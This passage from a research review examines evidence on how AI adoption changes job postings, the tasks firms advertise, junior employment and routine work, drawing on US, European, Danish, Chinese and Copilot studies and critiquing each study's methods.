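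Other European results are weaker or show no decline. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) divides French occupations into four groups by exposure and finds no clear relationship between exposure and growth in postings up to 2025. PwC's data come from Lightcast, not France Travail, and each group combines jobs from many sectors. If exposed occupations are common in growing sectors, the totals may not show a decline relative to other jobs in those sectors.

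LISER's *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026) covers more than 75 million vacancies in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg. Postings for occupations exposed to AI rose between 2018 and 2023. This is compatible with Coface's results, since LISER's data end in the year Coface's gap first appeared.

In Switzerland, postings for sales, administrative and commercial jobs, including accounting, fell by 20% in 2025, according to kmu.admin.ch's *Artificial intelligence begins to weigh on the labor market* (2026). Total vacancies in the fourth quarter were only 4% lower than a year earlier. These figures don't separate the effect of AI from other causes.

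### Why the estimates differ

The table lists the main estimates of the change in postings. They are not directly comparable because the studies divide occupations differently.

| Study | Place and period | Comparison | Change in postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | United States, 2018 to mid-2025 | More and less replaceable halves of occupations, at similar exposure | −12% |
| Zakerinia and colleagues | United States, 2019 to March 2025 | Occupations prone to automation | −13% |
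| Zakerinia and colleagues | United States, 2019 to March 2025 | Occupations prone to augmentation | +20% |
| Dodini and Smith | Texas, to early 2025 | Ten points of automatable tasks, within an industry | About −8% |
| Liberty Street Economics | United States, 2018 to 2025 | Anthropic score of at least 0.2 and below 0.2 | Relative decline that began before 2022 |
| Hartley and colleagues | United States, February 2021 to February 2025 | Ten points of Eloundou and colleagues' index | −0.9%, not significant |
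| Hartley and colleagues | United States, February 2021 to February 2025 | Ten points of Anthropic's score | −3%, significant |
| Coface | France, to the third quarter of 2026 | Ten points of exposure, within a sector | −12.4% |

The results depend heavily on the exposure measure. Hartley and colleagues' results became significant when they replaced one exposure score with another and changed little else. The occupations that score highest on Anthropic's measure are mostly in software and web design, so estimates that use it depend heavily on the slump in technology hiring. Studies that use Eloundou and colleagues' index give more weight to occupations such as writing and interpreting, where AI may replace some workers and help others.

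The estimated fall can also depend on the base period. If postings in exposed occupations were already falling relative to others, the fall after ChatGPT's release looks larger the further back the data go. Liu and colleagues' data start in 2018 and Hartley and colleagues' in February 2021, which could explain some of the difference between their estimates, although Liu and colleagues found no significant trend before the release.

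Controls for industry can also shift the estimate in either direction. In the United States, exposed occupations are concentrated in sectors where hiring slowed after 2022, so comparing jobs within an industry should remove part of the fall. But if AI lets software companies manage with fewer people overall, the controls remove that effect too. Dodini and Smith's comparison is therefore a better test of whether employers favour less exposed jobs than of how much AI has reduced hiring.

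Weighting matters because occupations vary in size. Suppose one exposed occupation has 10,000 postings, which fall by 5%, and ten others have 100 each, which fall by 30%. The average fall is 28% if every occupation counts equally, but 7% if researchers weight each by its number of postings, which gives the fall in total postings. The New York Fed weights by vacancies, so small occupations with erratic numbers have little influence on its results.

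### Fewer postings and routine tasks

Even if AI caused a 12% fall in postings for exposed occupations, the work in those occupations might be no less routine than before. For example, the chain of shops in the first section advertised for half as many accounts clerks but did not change the clerks' tasks.

A fall in postings also does not necessarily mean that fewer people do the work. Suppose a firm employs 100 clerks and replaces the 15 who leave each year. If clerks become nervous about finding another job and only 12 leave, the firm's postings fall by 20%, even though it still employs 100 clerks. Difference-in-differences removes this effect only if people in other occupations become equally reluctant to leave.

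The occupations losing postings may not be the routine ones, since exposed work such as writing and programming often follows no explicit rules. The most relevant evidence on routine work comes from Liu and colleagues, who report a 40% fall in postings for administrative support, and Zakerinia and colleagues, who report a 13% fall for jobs with many structured and repetitive tasks.

Postings may also hold up in the occupations whose tasks change most. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, find that higher average exposure reduces demand for an occupation, but that concentrating exposure in a few tasks offsets some of the loss, because workers can move their effort to other tasks. For example, if AI takes over all of a clerk's invoice coding but none of the other work, the clerk can spend the time saved on queries, and the firm may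 keep advertising the job without the coding. If AI instead speeds up every task a little, the firm may advertise fewer clerk jobs but list the same tasks.

Zakerinia and colleagues examined the skills listed in postings as well as the number of postings. They found that postings in automation-prone occupations listed 7% fewer skills after ChatGPT's release, and fewer new skills. Postings in augmentation-prone occupations listed more AI-related skills, such as writing prompts. A shorter list of skills could mean that a job became less routine, if employers dropped data entry, or more routine, if they dropped problem-solving.

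## Do adopting employers remove tasks from the jobs they still advertise?

Adopting employers may remove some tasks from the jobs they still advertise, but the evidence is weak. At US firms that adopted generative AI, postings for junior jobs seem to have lost some of the tasks most exposed to it, while postings for senior jobs have not. The estimated loss is small and only marginally significant, and the tasks most exposed to AI are often not routine.

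The estimate comes from the May 2026 version of Hosseini and Lichtinger's paper, and three other studies help interpret it. Hampole and colleagues made a similar comparison for firms that adopted earlier kinds of AI. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, studied US software developer vacancies. *Toward Sustainable Workforce Development* (2026) covers the skills listed in 67 million Chinese job postings.

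An ideal study would observe which firms use generative AI, follow the same occupation at the same firm, and count routine tasks. The table shows how close each of the four studies comes to this ideal.

| Study | Observes adoption? | Follows the same job at the same firm? | Covers generative AI? | Measures routine work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Yes, from job postings | Yes | Yes | No |
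| Hampole and colleagues | Yes, from résumés | Yes | Barely: data end in 2023 | No |
| Westby and colleagues | No | No: same job titles, any firm | Yes | No |
| *Toward Sustainable Workforce Development* | No | No: same firm, all its jobs | Partly | Yes |

### Three effects on junior work

Experiments usually find that generative AI helps less experienced workers most, which might lead employers to hire more of them. Hosseini and Lichtinger built a model to explain why the opposite could happen. A firm's tasks run from simple to complex. Junior staff do the simpler ones up to some threshold, and senior staff do the rest. When the firm adopts AI,

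change in junior labour = − labour on tasks AI takes over + change in labour on tasks juniors keep + labour on tasks juniors take over from seniors

They call the three parts displacement, productivity and reallocation. Suppose an accounts department has ten tasks that take ten hours a week each. Clerks do the six simplest and accountants do the other four. AI takes over two of the clerks' tasks, which removes 20 hours (displacement). It also makes the clerks 25% faster at their other four tasks, which cuts each from ten hours to eight and removes another eight hours in total (productivity). Because AI helps the clerks more than the accountants, the firm gives the clerks one of the accountants' tasks, which adds ten hours (reallocation). The clerks' work falls from 60 hours to 42.

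The "productivity effect" here is not the effect of the same name described earlier, in which lower costs bring in more business. Hosseini and Lichtinger hold the firm's output fixed, so AI can't create extra work by helping the firm to grow. For a task that juniors keep, the hours change by a factor of

ρ × (1 + δ)^(σ − 1)

where δ is the juniors' gain in productivity, σ measures how easily the firm can replace the output of one task with that of another, and ρ is at most 1 and reflects the fall in the firm's costs. In the example, the firm needs a fixed amount of every task, so σ is 0, ρ is 1 and the factor is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Whenever σ is 1 or less, faster juniors mean fewer junior hours. If σ is greater than 1, the firm may shift towards the tasks that have become cheaper and want more junior labour.

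The model assumes that AI mostly takes over junior tasks. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked this against Anthropic's records of Claude use during one week in November 2025. In occupations with mostly junior staff, people handed the task over to Claude in 52% of the uses that Anthropic could classify, compared with 40% in occupations with mostly senior staff. However, simple instructions to produce something were about equally common in both groups. The gap arises mainly because people in the senior occupations used Claude more for revising and checking work.

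The model predicts that adopting firms will drop exposed tasks from their junior job postings and add tasks that senior staff used to do.

### Scoring the change in a task

Hosseini and Lichtinger tested the predictions on the 355,013 postings from 1,000 firms that they had matched to O*NET tasks. GPT-4o-mini also labelled each posting as junior or senior. Its instructions gave "bookkeeper" as an example of a junior job, so most accounts clerk postings probably count as junior.

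For each combination of task, firm, occupation and seniority, they calculated the share of postings that included the task in two periods. The earlier one runs from the third quarter of 2021 to the end of 2022, and the later one from January 2023 to early April 2025. They then scored the change as

score = 200 × (later share − earlier share) / (later share + earlier share)

If a firm included "match invoices to orders" in 20% of its clerk postings in the earlier period and 15% in the later one, the score is 200 × (−5/35) = −28.6, compared with an ordinary percentage change of −25%. The advantage of this formula is that it can handle tasks that appear or disappear. A task that vanishes scores −200 and a new one scores +200, whereas the percentage change for a new task is undefined. Adding AI skills to an advertisement doesn't lower the score of the other tasks, because the shares are of postings,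 not of the items listed in them.

The main regression is

score = β × exposure × adopter + task effect + firm-by-occupation effect + error

Exposure is the task's rating on Eloundou and colleagues' scale, in standard deviations. Adopter is 1 for firms that posted at least one vacancy for an "integrator", someone who builds or runs generative AI systems, and 0 for others. The task effects remove changes common to all firms, such as employers everywhere no longer mentioning fax machines. The firm-by-occupation effects remove changes common to all tasks in one job at one firm, such as a firm shortening its clerk advertisements. The coefficient β then measures whether exposed tasks declined more, relative to unexposed ones, at adopting firms than at other firms.

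Suppose writing to suppliers is one of the tasks most exposed to AI and filing is one of the least exposed. A firm that adopts AI cuts the share of its clerk postings that mention writing to suppliers from 20% to 15%, and a firm that hasn't adopted AI cuts it from 20% to 17.7%. Neither firm changes how often it mentions filing. The scores for writing to suppliers are −28.6 and −12.2, a difference of 16.4. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the gap in exposure between the most and least exposed tasks at about four standard deviations, so β would be about −16.4/4, or −4.1.

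### Junior and senior postings

The estimate for junior postings is −4.1. The table gives all the main results in points per standard deviation of exposure, with standard errors in brackets.

| | With firm effects | With firm-by-occupation effects |
|---|---|---|
| Junior postings, analysed alone | −3.9 (2.1) | −4.1 (2.3) |
| Senior postings, analysed alone | +2.4 (3.2) | +1.9 (3.1) |
| Junior postings, analysed together with senior ones | −4.2 (1.8) | −3.7 (2.4) |
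| Difference between senior and junior postings | +6.9 (3.5) | +5.8 (3.2) |

The estimate of −4.1 for junior postings is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −8.7 to +0.5. Exposed tasks did not decline in senior postings. Analysing the two groups together with the stricter fixed effects shrinks the junior estimate to −3.7, which is not significant even at the 10% level.

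The last row is a triple difference. In a difference-in-differences, some other change at adopting firms can look like an effect of AI, for example if these firms adopted a new house style that leaves writing tasks out of all their advertisements. A triple difference subtracts the same comparison for a group that AI should affect less, here senior postings. If the house style applied to both groups, its effect would cancel out.

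The difference between the two groups is just significant at the 5% level with firm effects (p = 0.049), but not with firm-by-occupation effects (p = 0.072). Part of the difference comes from the rise in exposed tasks in senior postings, and that rise may be due to chance.

Hosseini and Lichtinger conclude that adopting firms removed exposed tasks from junior jobs within occupations, rather than only shifting their hiring between occupations. Including firm-by-occupation effects excludes such shifts, but it also makes the estimates less certain.

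### Did junior jobs gain harder tasks?

The model's other prediction concerns reallocation. If AI allowed clerks to take over accountants' work, tasks typical of senior postings should have become more common in adopters' junior postings. To test this, Hosseini and Lichtinger scored each task by the share of its mentions before 2023 that came from senior postings. "Compile budget data" would score 0.8 if four out of five of its mentions came from senior postings. They then reran the regressions with this score in place of exposure, using the 6,985 tasks with at least 20 mentions in the earlier period.

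There is no significant evidence that junior postings gained senior tasks. The estimate with the stricter fixed effects is −2.1 points per standard deviation, with a standard error of 3.4, and none of the other estimates differs significantly from zero. This doesn't rule out reallocation, because the margin of error extends to +4.5 points. Junior postings could have gained senior tasks about as fast as they lost AI-exposed ones without the test detecting it.

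### Exposed tasks and a small sample

The biggest problem with using these regressions to study routine work is that they measure tasks' exposure to AI, not whether the tasks are routine. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe junior work as routine, but their examples are debugging code and reviewing legal documents, and nobody can write down complete rules for either. In the invented clerk advertisement discussed earlier, dropping the most exposed tasks left only routine ones. Researchers could use the same data to answer the question by replacing the exposure score with a rating of whether each task follows explicit rules.

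The sample also probably includes few adopting firms, despite its 355,013 postings. Only 3.7% of firms in the full data are adopters. If the proportion in the sample is similar, about 37 of its 1,000 firms had adopted AI. The usual standard errors tend to be too small when so few firms are treated, so even the result's marginal significance may be overstated.

Individual scores are also noisy because some rest on few advertisements. The average firm posted about 158 junior advertisements over the whole period, across all its occupations. If a firm advertised for five clerks before 2023, and one of those advertisements mentioned the general ledger but no later ones did, the score is −200. Giving more weight to jobs with more postings reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

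The test also has only one period before ChatGPT's release, because the postings data begin in September 2021. The researchers therefore can't check whether adopters' junior postings were already losing exposed tasks.

### The date of adoption

The task regressions treat a firm as an adopter from January 2023 even if it posted its first integrator vacancy in 2025. About 400 firms a month posted their first such vacancy during 2024, and the rate rose in early 2025, so more than half of the 10,433 adopters in the full data posted their first one in 2024 or later. Many of the "after" postings therefore come from firms that had not yet shown any sign of adopting AI. If AI caused the loss of tasks, this makes the estimate too small.

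Hosseini and Lichtinger's employment analysis uses a staggered event study, which lines up firms by their own adoption dates. Suppose one firm posts its first integrator vacancy in August 2023 and another in November 2024. The researchers compare each firm's junior employment one, two or eight quarters after its own vacancy with the level just before it, relative to firms that hadn't adopted. A rise in interest rates would reach the two firms at different times relative to their adoption dates, so it would be less likely to look like an effect of AI. An ordinary regression could go wrong here because it would partly use early adopters as the comparison group for later ones. The researchers avoid this by using a method developed by Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna.

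In the eight quarters before adoption, junior employment followed the same path at both groups of firms. Junior employment began to fall at adopting firms about two quarters after the vacancy and was 8% lower after eight quarters, while senior employment did not fall.

This result fits poorly with a simpler comparison by calendar date in the same paper. In that comparison, junior employment at firms that ever adopted began to fall in early 2023 relative to firms that never did, and was about 9% lower after six quarters. But by mid-2024 more than a third of the adopters had not yet posted an integrator vacancy, and many others had only just done so. If employment begins to fall only two quarters after the vacancy, the average fall across all adopters should have been much smaller than 9%. The simpler comparison has no firm fixed effects, so changes in which firms employ any juniors could explain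 part of the gap.

Most of the decline in junior employment came from reduced hiring. After the start of 2023, adopters hired four fewer juniors per quarter relative to other firms, while departures fell by only about one. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this an 80% reduction, measured against an average of 5.1 junior hires per quarter in the earlier years. But that average seems to cover all firms, and adopters are much larger. The paper's descriptive figures imply that the average adopter hired about 15 juniors per quarter, so the reduction is closer to 25%.

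### Firms choose to adopt

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and their reasons may also affect their job postings. Economists call this endogenous adoption. A manufacturer that is reorganising its accounts department might hire an AI integrator and simplify its clerks' jobs as part of the same plan. Some or all of the simplification would then have happened without AI.

Hosseini and Lichtinger offer several replies:

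- Their comparison of junior and senior employment at the same firm, which allows for slumps in junior hiring across an industry, also shows a fall of about 9%.
- Adopters' junior employment didn't diverge from that of other firms before 2023.
- Adopters had not reacted more strongly than other firms to earlier changes in interest rates, as described in the section on trends.
- If a shortage of junior applicants had pushed firms into adopting AI, their vacancies should have held up. Instead, adopters' total postings fell relative to those of other firms from early 2023.
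- The fall is about as large under a wider definition of adoption that includes firms whose staff describe such work on LinkedIn.

These are good arguments against economy-wide or industry-wide explanations of the fall in employment. They do less to rule out other decisions a firm makes at about the same time as it adopts AI, such as the offshoring discussed earlier. They also concern only the number of jobs, and the evidence on tasks has no similar checks except the comparison with senior postings.

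Hampole and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that makes a firm more likely to adopt AI but has no other effect on its jobs. Their instrument was the growth in AI staff at the other companies a firm usually hires from. For example, UnitedHealth often recruits from the retailer Target. If Target expands its AI team, some of those people are likely to move to UnitedHealth, regardless of UnitedHealth's plans for its clerks. The researchers excluded AI staff when they measured the hiring links between firms.

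This approach isn't fully reliable, because people who move between companies bring other things with them. If a firm's recruits from Target also bring new accounting software or a different way of writing job advertisements, the estimated effect of AI will include the effects of those changes.

### Tasks that firms dropped before ChatGPT

Hampole and colleagues studied AI from 2010 to 2023, mainly at publicly traded US firms. They used a language model to identify the uses of AI that workers described in their résumés, then matched each use to similar tasks in O*NET. For example, one JPMorgan employee had worked on models that forecast risk and fraud in lending. The closest match was a credit analyst task, preparing reports on the risk of lending money.

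They then linked each task to the skills listed in job postings and calculated, for each occupation at each firm, the share of listed skills related to that task. Over five years, an increase of one standard deviation in a task's exposure to the firm's AI reduced this share by 4.5%. This estimate uses the instrument and compares tasks within the same occupation at the same firm. Without the instrument the reduction is 4.7%, so selective adoption seems to have made little difference. The regression has more than 13 million observations, and the estimate is highly significant.

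Hampole and colleagues' estimate is close to Hosseini and Lichtinger's four points, and both studies use the same formula for growth, but the similarity means little because a standard deviation of exposure is a different quantity in each. More importantly, both estimates have the same sign, and Hampole and colleagues' is far more precise. Firms seem to stop asking for skills when AI takes over the tasks that need them.

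These tasks are often not routine, however. In this study, exposure is highest in well-paid occupations, and judging the risk of a loan requires more than following simple rules. Changes after 2022 are also harder to interpret because firms that use generative AI may often have used earlier AI too, so their postings may already have been losing exposed tasks for years.

Hampole and colleagues found that demand for an occupation falls with its average exposure but is higher when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. In their instrumental-variable estimates, an increase of one standard deviation in average exposure reduced an occupation's employment within the firm by about 14% over five years, while the same increase in concentration raised it by about 8%. An occupation may therefore survive losing a task, as in the earlier example of the clerk who no longer codes invoices.

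### What employers ask of junior developers

Generative AI spread early in software development. Westby and colleagues classified postings requiring three years of experience or less as junior and those requiring four or more as senior. In the year after ChatGPT's release, junior postings for software developers fell by about 14% relative to senior ones. A triple-difference estimate suggests that this fall was 11% to 13% larger than in other computing occupations, where junior postings also declined. Among mechanical engineers, who are less exposed to generative AI, the balance between junior and senior postings did not change noticeably.

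The average experience employers required of software developers also rose, from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 years a year later. Using a decomposition like those described earlier, the researchers attribute about 0.35 years to higher requirements within job titles and only 0.01 to a change in the mix of titles.

The rise in required experience for jobs that employers still advertise does not necessarily mean that the tasks changed. An employer can ask for an extra year of experience because more people are applying, without changing the work. Each job title also covers many employers, so part of the rise could come from a change in which firms were hiring. Finally, raising a requirement from three years to four turns a junior posting into a senior one, so the fall in junior postings and the rise in required experience may partly be the same change measured twice.

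The evidence on skills is harder to use. For each skill, Westby and colleagues calculated the junior share of postings that required it. They projected the trend from October 2021 to October 2022 forward to November 2023 and compared the result with the actual share. The largest gain over the projection was for interpersonal communication, where the junior share was 20.9% and the projection was 0%. But the projection reached zero only because the researchers extended a downward trend that far. The next largest gain was 3.6 percentage points, for problem solving, and attention to detail gained 2 points. The junior shares for machine learning and artificial intelligence were 17 and 14 points below their projections.

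Problem solving suggests less routine work, but an employer might ask for attention to detail from someone who matches invoices all day. Both are skills rather than tasks, and the researchers did not classify skills as routine or nonroutine.

The figures suggest that AI skills haven't protected junior jobs. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior developer postings that required AI or machine learning skills fell 46%, from 1,915 to 1,029 a month, while senior ones fell 9%, from 4,338 to 3,934. The paper gives the junior decline as 86.1% because it divides the drop by the later number instead of the earlier one.

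### Routine skills in Chinese postings

Of the four studies, only *Toward Sustainable Workforce Development* measures routine work directly. The study, by economists at two universities in Guangzhou, uses postings from the job sites 51job and Zhaopin from 2019 to 2024. A language model identified which of O*NET's 35 general skills each posting required, and the researchers sorted these skills into four categories. Routine cognitive skills, which involve processing information by rules, made up 28% of the skills at the average firm. Routine manual skills, such as operating equipment, made up 8%.

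One study measured firms' exposure to AI by comparing task descriptions in China's official classification of occupations with the text of AI patents. It calculated exposure separately for routine tasks, which AI might take over, and nonroutine tasks, which AI might help with. When a firm's exposure through routine tasks was one standard deviation higher, the share of routine cognitive skills in its job postings the next year was about 0.3 percentage points lower, but the share of routine manual skills was 1 point higher. The combined share of routine skills was therefore more than half a point higher.

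The split between cognitive and manual work is plausible, since generative AI can enter data but can't operate a forklift, but the fall in routine cognitive skills is only about 1% of their average share. The study presents its results as correlations, and its exposure measure shows what AI could do in a firm's jobs, not whether the firm uses it. Nearly four of the six years of data come before ChatGPT's release, and the study doesn't separate generative AI from other kinds.

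The method can also show a fall in routine cognitive skills that AI did not cause. Half of the firms post eight or fewer jobs a year. Suppose a firm that usually advertises for two clerks a year needs four one year. Its exposure is high that year because clerks' jobs contain many routine tasks, and the next year it probably goes back to advertising for two. The researchers compare exposure in one year with skills in the next, so they would find that these skills declined after exposure rose.

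The shares also combine all of a firm's postings. A firm that advertises for fewer clerks and more machine operators would show the same shift from cognitive to manual routine skills as one that replaces data entry with moving boxes in its clerks' jobs.

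## Do studies of the work people actually do agree with the job postings?

They agree in part. Like some studies of postings, studies of people at work suggest that generative AI is changing tasks within occupations, but they find little effect on the pay and hours of existing staff. Hardly any measure routine tasks, so they can't confirm that AI is reducing those.

### Danish workers and their pay records

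In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, to survey Danish workers about chatbots. They invited 115,000 people in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants and office clerks, to take part in late 2023 and again in late 2024. About 25,000 answered each time. Statistics Denmark sent the invitations to people's official digital mailboxes, so the researchers could match every answer to monthly records of that person's pay, hours and occupation since 2008. The records also cover colleagues who weren't surveyed and people who have since left the workplace.

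The survey gives a better measure of adoption than job postings. According to workers, about 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use, 21% merely allowed it and 6% banned it. Even where employers offered no encouragement, software or training, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work. Only 3.7% of US firms count as adopters under Hosseini and Lichtinger's vacancy-based measure. The Danish figure covers only exposed occupations, but the gap is so wide that postings must miss most ordinary use.

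In 2024, chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than non-users whose employers didn't, and other users earned about 4% more than that same group. These workers already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so the 2024 gap alone isn't evidence that AI raised their pay. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences, with November 2022 as the reference month, and compared people in the same occupation and of similar age, gender and experience.

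The estimated effect of chatbots on users' earnings and recorded hours was close to zero. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the data rule out an average change of more than 2% in either. The effect was also close to zero for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect, but the margins of error for a single occupation are wide, so the evidence on office clerks alone is weak.

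Results for workplaces were similar. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed by no more than 2% relative to other workplaces. Within an occupation, observable characteristics such as age, size and productivity explain only 1.3% of the variation between firms in encouragement, so firms that encouraged chatbots and firms that didn't are more alike than the adopters and non-adopters in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data.

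Early-career employment has also declined in several exposed occupations in Denmark. The early-career share of jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8%. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates rule out a fall of more than a third of a point at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. If all of these workplaces (43% of the total) had the largest fall compatible with the data, AI adoption would explain about 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), less than a quarter of the decline.

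The Danish result conflicts with Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that junior employment fell by 8% to 9% at adopting US firms. The most likely reason is that the two studies define adoption differently. A firm that recruits someone to build AI into its work is probably planning a larger reorganisation than one that tells its staff to try ChatGPT. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves became common.

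Because difference-in-differences measures only relative changes, it would also miss a fall in hiring at every Danish employer, for example if all of them expected AI to do clerks' work soon. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this problem, but reply that the exposed occupations kept a stable 20% of all hours and earnings in the economy, and that 99.5% of non-users said AI had not affected their pay. These are good reasons to doubt a large effect on workers who already had jobs, but weaker evidence about people employers never hired.

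### Tasks that workers gained

Chatbots did change what some people do. About 17% of users whose employers had taken initiative on AI had begun doing entirely new tasks because of it, compared with about 8% of users whose employers had not. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure.

About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved generating content, such as marketing copy, 35% involved checking AI output or making sure AI was used ethically and lawfully, and about 26% involved fitting AI tools into how a workplace operates. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had new work. One in ten teachers who did not use AI reported new tasks, mostly dealing with students who did.

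Such changes would not appear in data on pay, hours or vacancies. Suppose a clerk who works 37 hours a week spends 20 of them entering invoices, and AI cuts this to 12. The clerk uses the eight spare hours to check the AI's entries and answer suppliers' queries. The clerk's hours and pay are unchanged and the firm has no vacancy to advertise, but invoice entry has fallen from 54% to 32% of the clerk's week.

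The survey can't show whether routine work fell, because Humlum and Vestergaard report which tasks workers gained, not which ones they gave up. Some of the new tasks may also be routine. Checking that an invoice has the right account code, for example, means applying a rule, unlike judging whether a chatbot's letter will offend a supplier.

More capable AI may create more checking work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer. By August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they began building tools to monitor it. Few employers use AI this heavily, and Anthropic has an interest in AI's success, so these findings are at best an early sign of what other offices may face.

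Chatbot users in Denmark were also more likely to have changed occupation. Between November 2022 and December 2024, the time they worked in their current occupation rose by about 4% of a full-time job more than it did for non-users. The link was strongest in IT support, followed by office clerks. Chatbots may help people enter these jobs, or people new to a job may use chatbots because they need more help. Either way, some clerks may do different tasks from earlier clerks because different people now hold the jobs.

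### German workers before ChatGPT

Gathmann, Grimm and Winkler (2024), in *AI, Task Changes in Jobs, and Worker Reallocation*, did measure routine tasks, but in a period that ended before generative AI spread. They used the German surveys of 2006, 2012 and 2018, from the same series that Spitz-Oener used for earlier decades. The surveys asked workers how often they performed each of 17 tasks. The economists sorted these into routine, nonroutine abstract and nonroutine manual tasks, then calculated

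routine share = number of routine tasks performed ÷ number of all tasks performed × 100

The study measured industries' exposure to AI using about 7,000 European patents granted or applied for up to 2018. Each patent's technical classification indicates which industries are likely to use the invention, so a software company's patent might count towards machinery manufacturing. Industries with more AI patents also advertised more jobs requiring AI skills, which suggests that the measure reflects actual use of AI. Most of the inventions were tools for data analysis, image recognition or predicting when machines will fail. Makers of computers and consumer electronics were the most exposed.

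A one-standard-deviation increase in an industry's exposure to AI raised the routine share of workers' tasks by about one percentage point and lowered the abstract share by about the same amount, contrary to the idea that AI removes routine work. Most of this change happened within occupations. The effect was small and statistically insignificant in the 2006 survey but had more than doubled by 2018. By contrast, an equivalent increase in exposure to robots cut the routine share by 0.9 points in total and 0.6 points within occupations.

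Two tasks account for most of the AI result. Workers in exposed industries became about three percentage points less likely to gather information, investigate or document, which counts as abstract work. They became more likely to monitor or operate machines and technical processes, which counts as routine work. For example, a technician who used to look up a fault in a handbook might now watch a system that diagnoses it.

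Gathmann and colleagues call this kind of monitoring "high-level" routine work because the people who do it also use computers. They don't think workers are returning to tasks a machine could easily take over. Much of this monitoring may not be routine by this report's definition, since evaluating an algorithm's results often requires judgement.

The categories fit office work badly. None of the 17 tasks covers bookkeeping or data entry. An accounts clerk would probably choose "gathering information, investigating or documenting" and "working with computers", and Gathmann and colleagues class both as nonroutine. The routine category consists of machine work, production, transport and storage, and measuring or quality checks. A clerk who only copies figures into a ledger could therefore have a routine share of zero. If AI took over the copying, it would show up in the study as a decline in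 abstract tasks.

Gathmann and colleagues' findings about manufacturing are more convincing, and they matter for interpreting the postings because they show that AI can add tasks that economists call routine. But they aren't evidence about ChatGPT, because a language model can do a clerk's writing, which the industrial systems of 2018 could not.

### How Copilot changed the working week

Surveys depend on people's memories of what they did, whereas software logs record it directly, and an experiment can show whether AI caused a change. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used logs and an experiment to study Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft ran the experiment with 66 large firms, giving Copilot to about half of 7,137 office workers.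 The workers who got it were chosen at random, which avoids the selection problems described in earlier sections.

In the second half of the six-month experiment, the 80% of these workers who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email, according to Dillon and colleagues. Before the experiment, participants had averaged 11.7 hours a week. Copilot users also worked less outside normal hours. However, the researchers found no change in the number or mix of tasks people did.

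This does not necessarily contradict the evidence that adopting firms remove exposed tasks from junior postings, because the experiment tested what happens when a few individuals get a new tool, not what happens when a firm redesigns its jobs. Each firm could buy only 300 licences, and the typical participant had just one close colleague with Copilot. A manager would be unlikely to take invoice queries out of the clerk's job if only one clerk in ten had Copilot. In an earlier version of the paper, the largest changes were in tasks people could do alone, such as reading email, while time in meetings stayed about the same.

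The logs record how long people worked on emails but not what they wrote, so two hours saved could come from routine replies about payment dates or from delicate negotiation. Among workers who received Copilot, average use ranged across firms from 6% to 75% of weeks. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though a finding of no change in tasks does little to promote it.

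Software developers did change their mix of tasks in an earlier study, *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024). GitHub, a site that hosts open-source software (software anyone can use and modify), gave the maintainers of the most popular projects free access to its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. The researchers compared developers just above the cutoff for free access with otherwise similar developers just below it. Access increased coding by about 12% and reduced project management by about 25%.

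The developers thus did more of the task that AI helped with. People can do more of a task when it gets faster, as with the clerks who handle more invoices when coding each one takes less time. But many open-source developers choose their own work and may have preferred writing code to managing other people's contributions, a choice that accounts clerks usually don't have. The study covers mid-2022 to mid-2024, when the assistant mostly suggested code as people typed, so it is better evidence about how people use spare time than about tools that write whole programs.

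### Delegated and assisted tasks

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, shows which tasks people hand over and which they do with AI's help. A program sorts conversations into two groups. In automated use, the person gives an instruction such as "translate this document" and then does little more than ask for corrections. In assisted use, which Anthropic calls augmentation, the person works on a task with Claude, learns from it or asks it to check something.

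Neither assisted nor automated use dominates in ordinary conversations with Claude. Anthropic (2026) reported that 52% of conversations on Claude's website in November 2025 were assisted and 45% automated, whereas automated use had been ahead in August. Firms that connect Claude to their own software delegate much more. Office and administrative tasks, including sorting email, processing documents and scheduling, made up 13% of this business traffic in November, up three percentage points from August.

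Some of the clearest signs that firms are automating clerical work are in data entry. Data entry keyers have one of the largest shares of working time that Claude could cover successfully among the occupations in Anthropic's index. Claude handles only two of their nine tasks, but one of them, reading source documents and entering the data, takes up most of their time. Anthropic thinks AI is probably replacing manual work here.

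According to Anthropic's next report, the assisted share rose slightly on the website in February 2026, and the automated share fell sharply in business traffic. Coding work was moving from the website to business traffic at the time, so the fall in automation may be the kind of composition effect described earlier. It doesn't show that firms took clerical work back from AI.

The latest report, from June 2026, sorts conversations by what they produce. People at work most often use Claude for documents and reports (20% of work conversations), explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%). Anthropic (2026) also rated how many decisions people leave to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. They left the fewest to it for calculations and translations, and the most for apps, websites and presentations.

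Routine tasks can therefore count as automated but score low on autonomy, so a low autonomy score doesn't mean that a person is doing the work. Translating a document counts as automated because the person hands over the whole task, but Claude has little to decide because the text largely determines the translation. The same would be true of matching invoices to orders.

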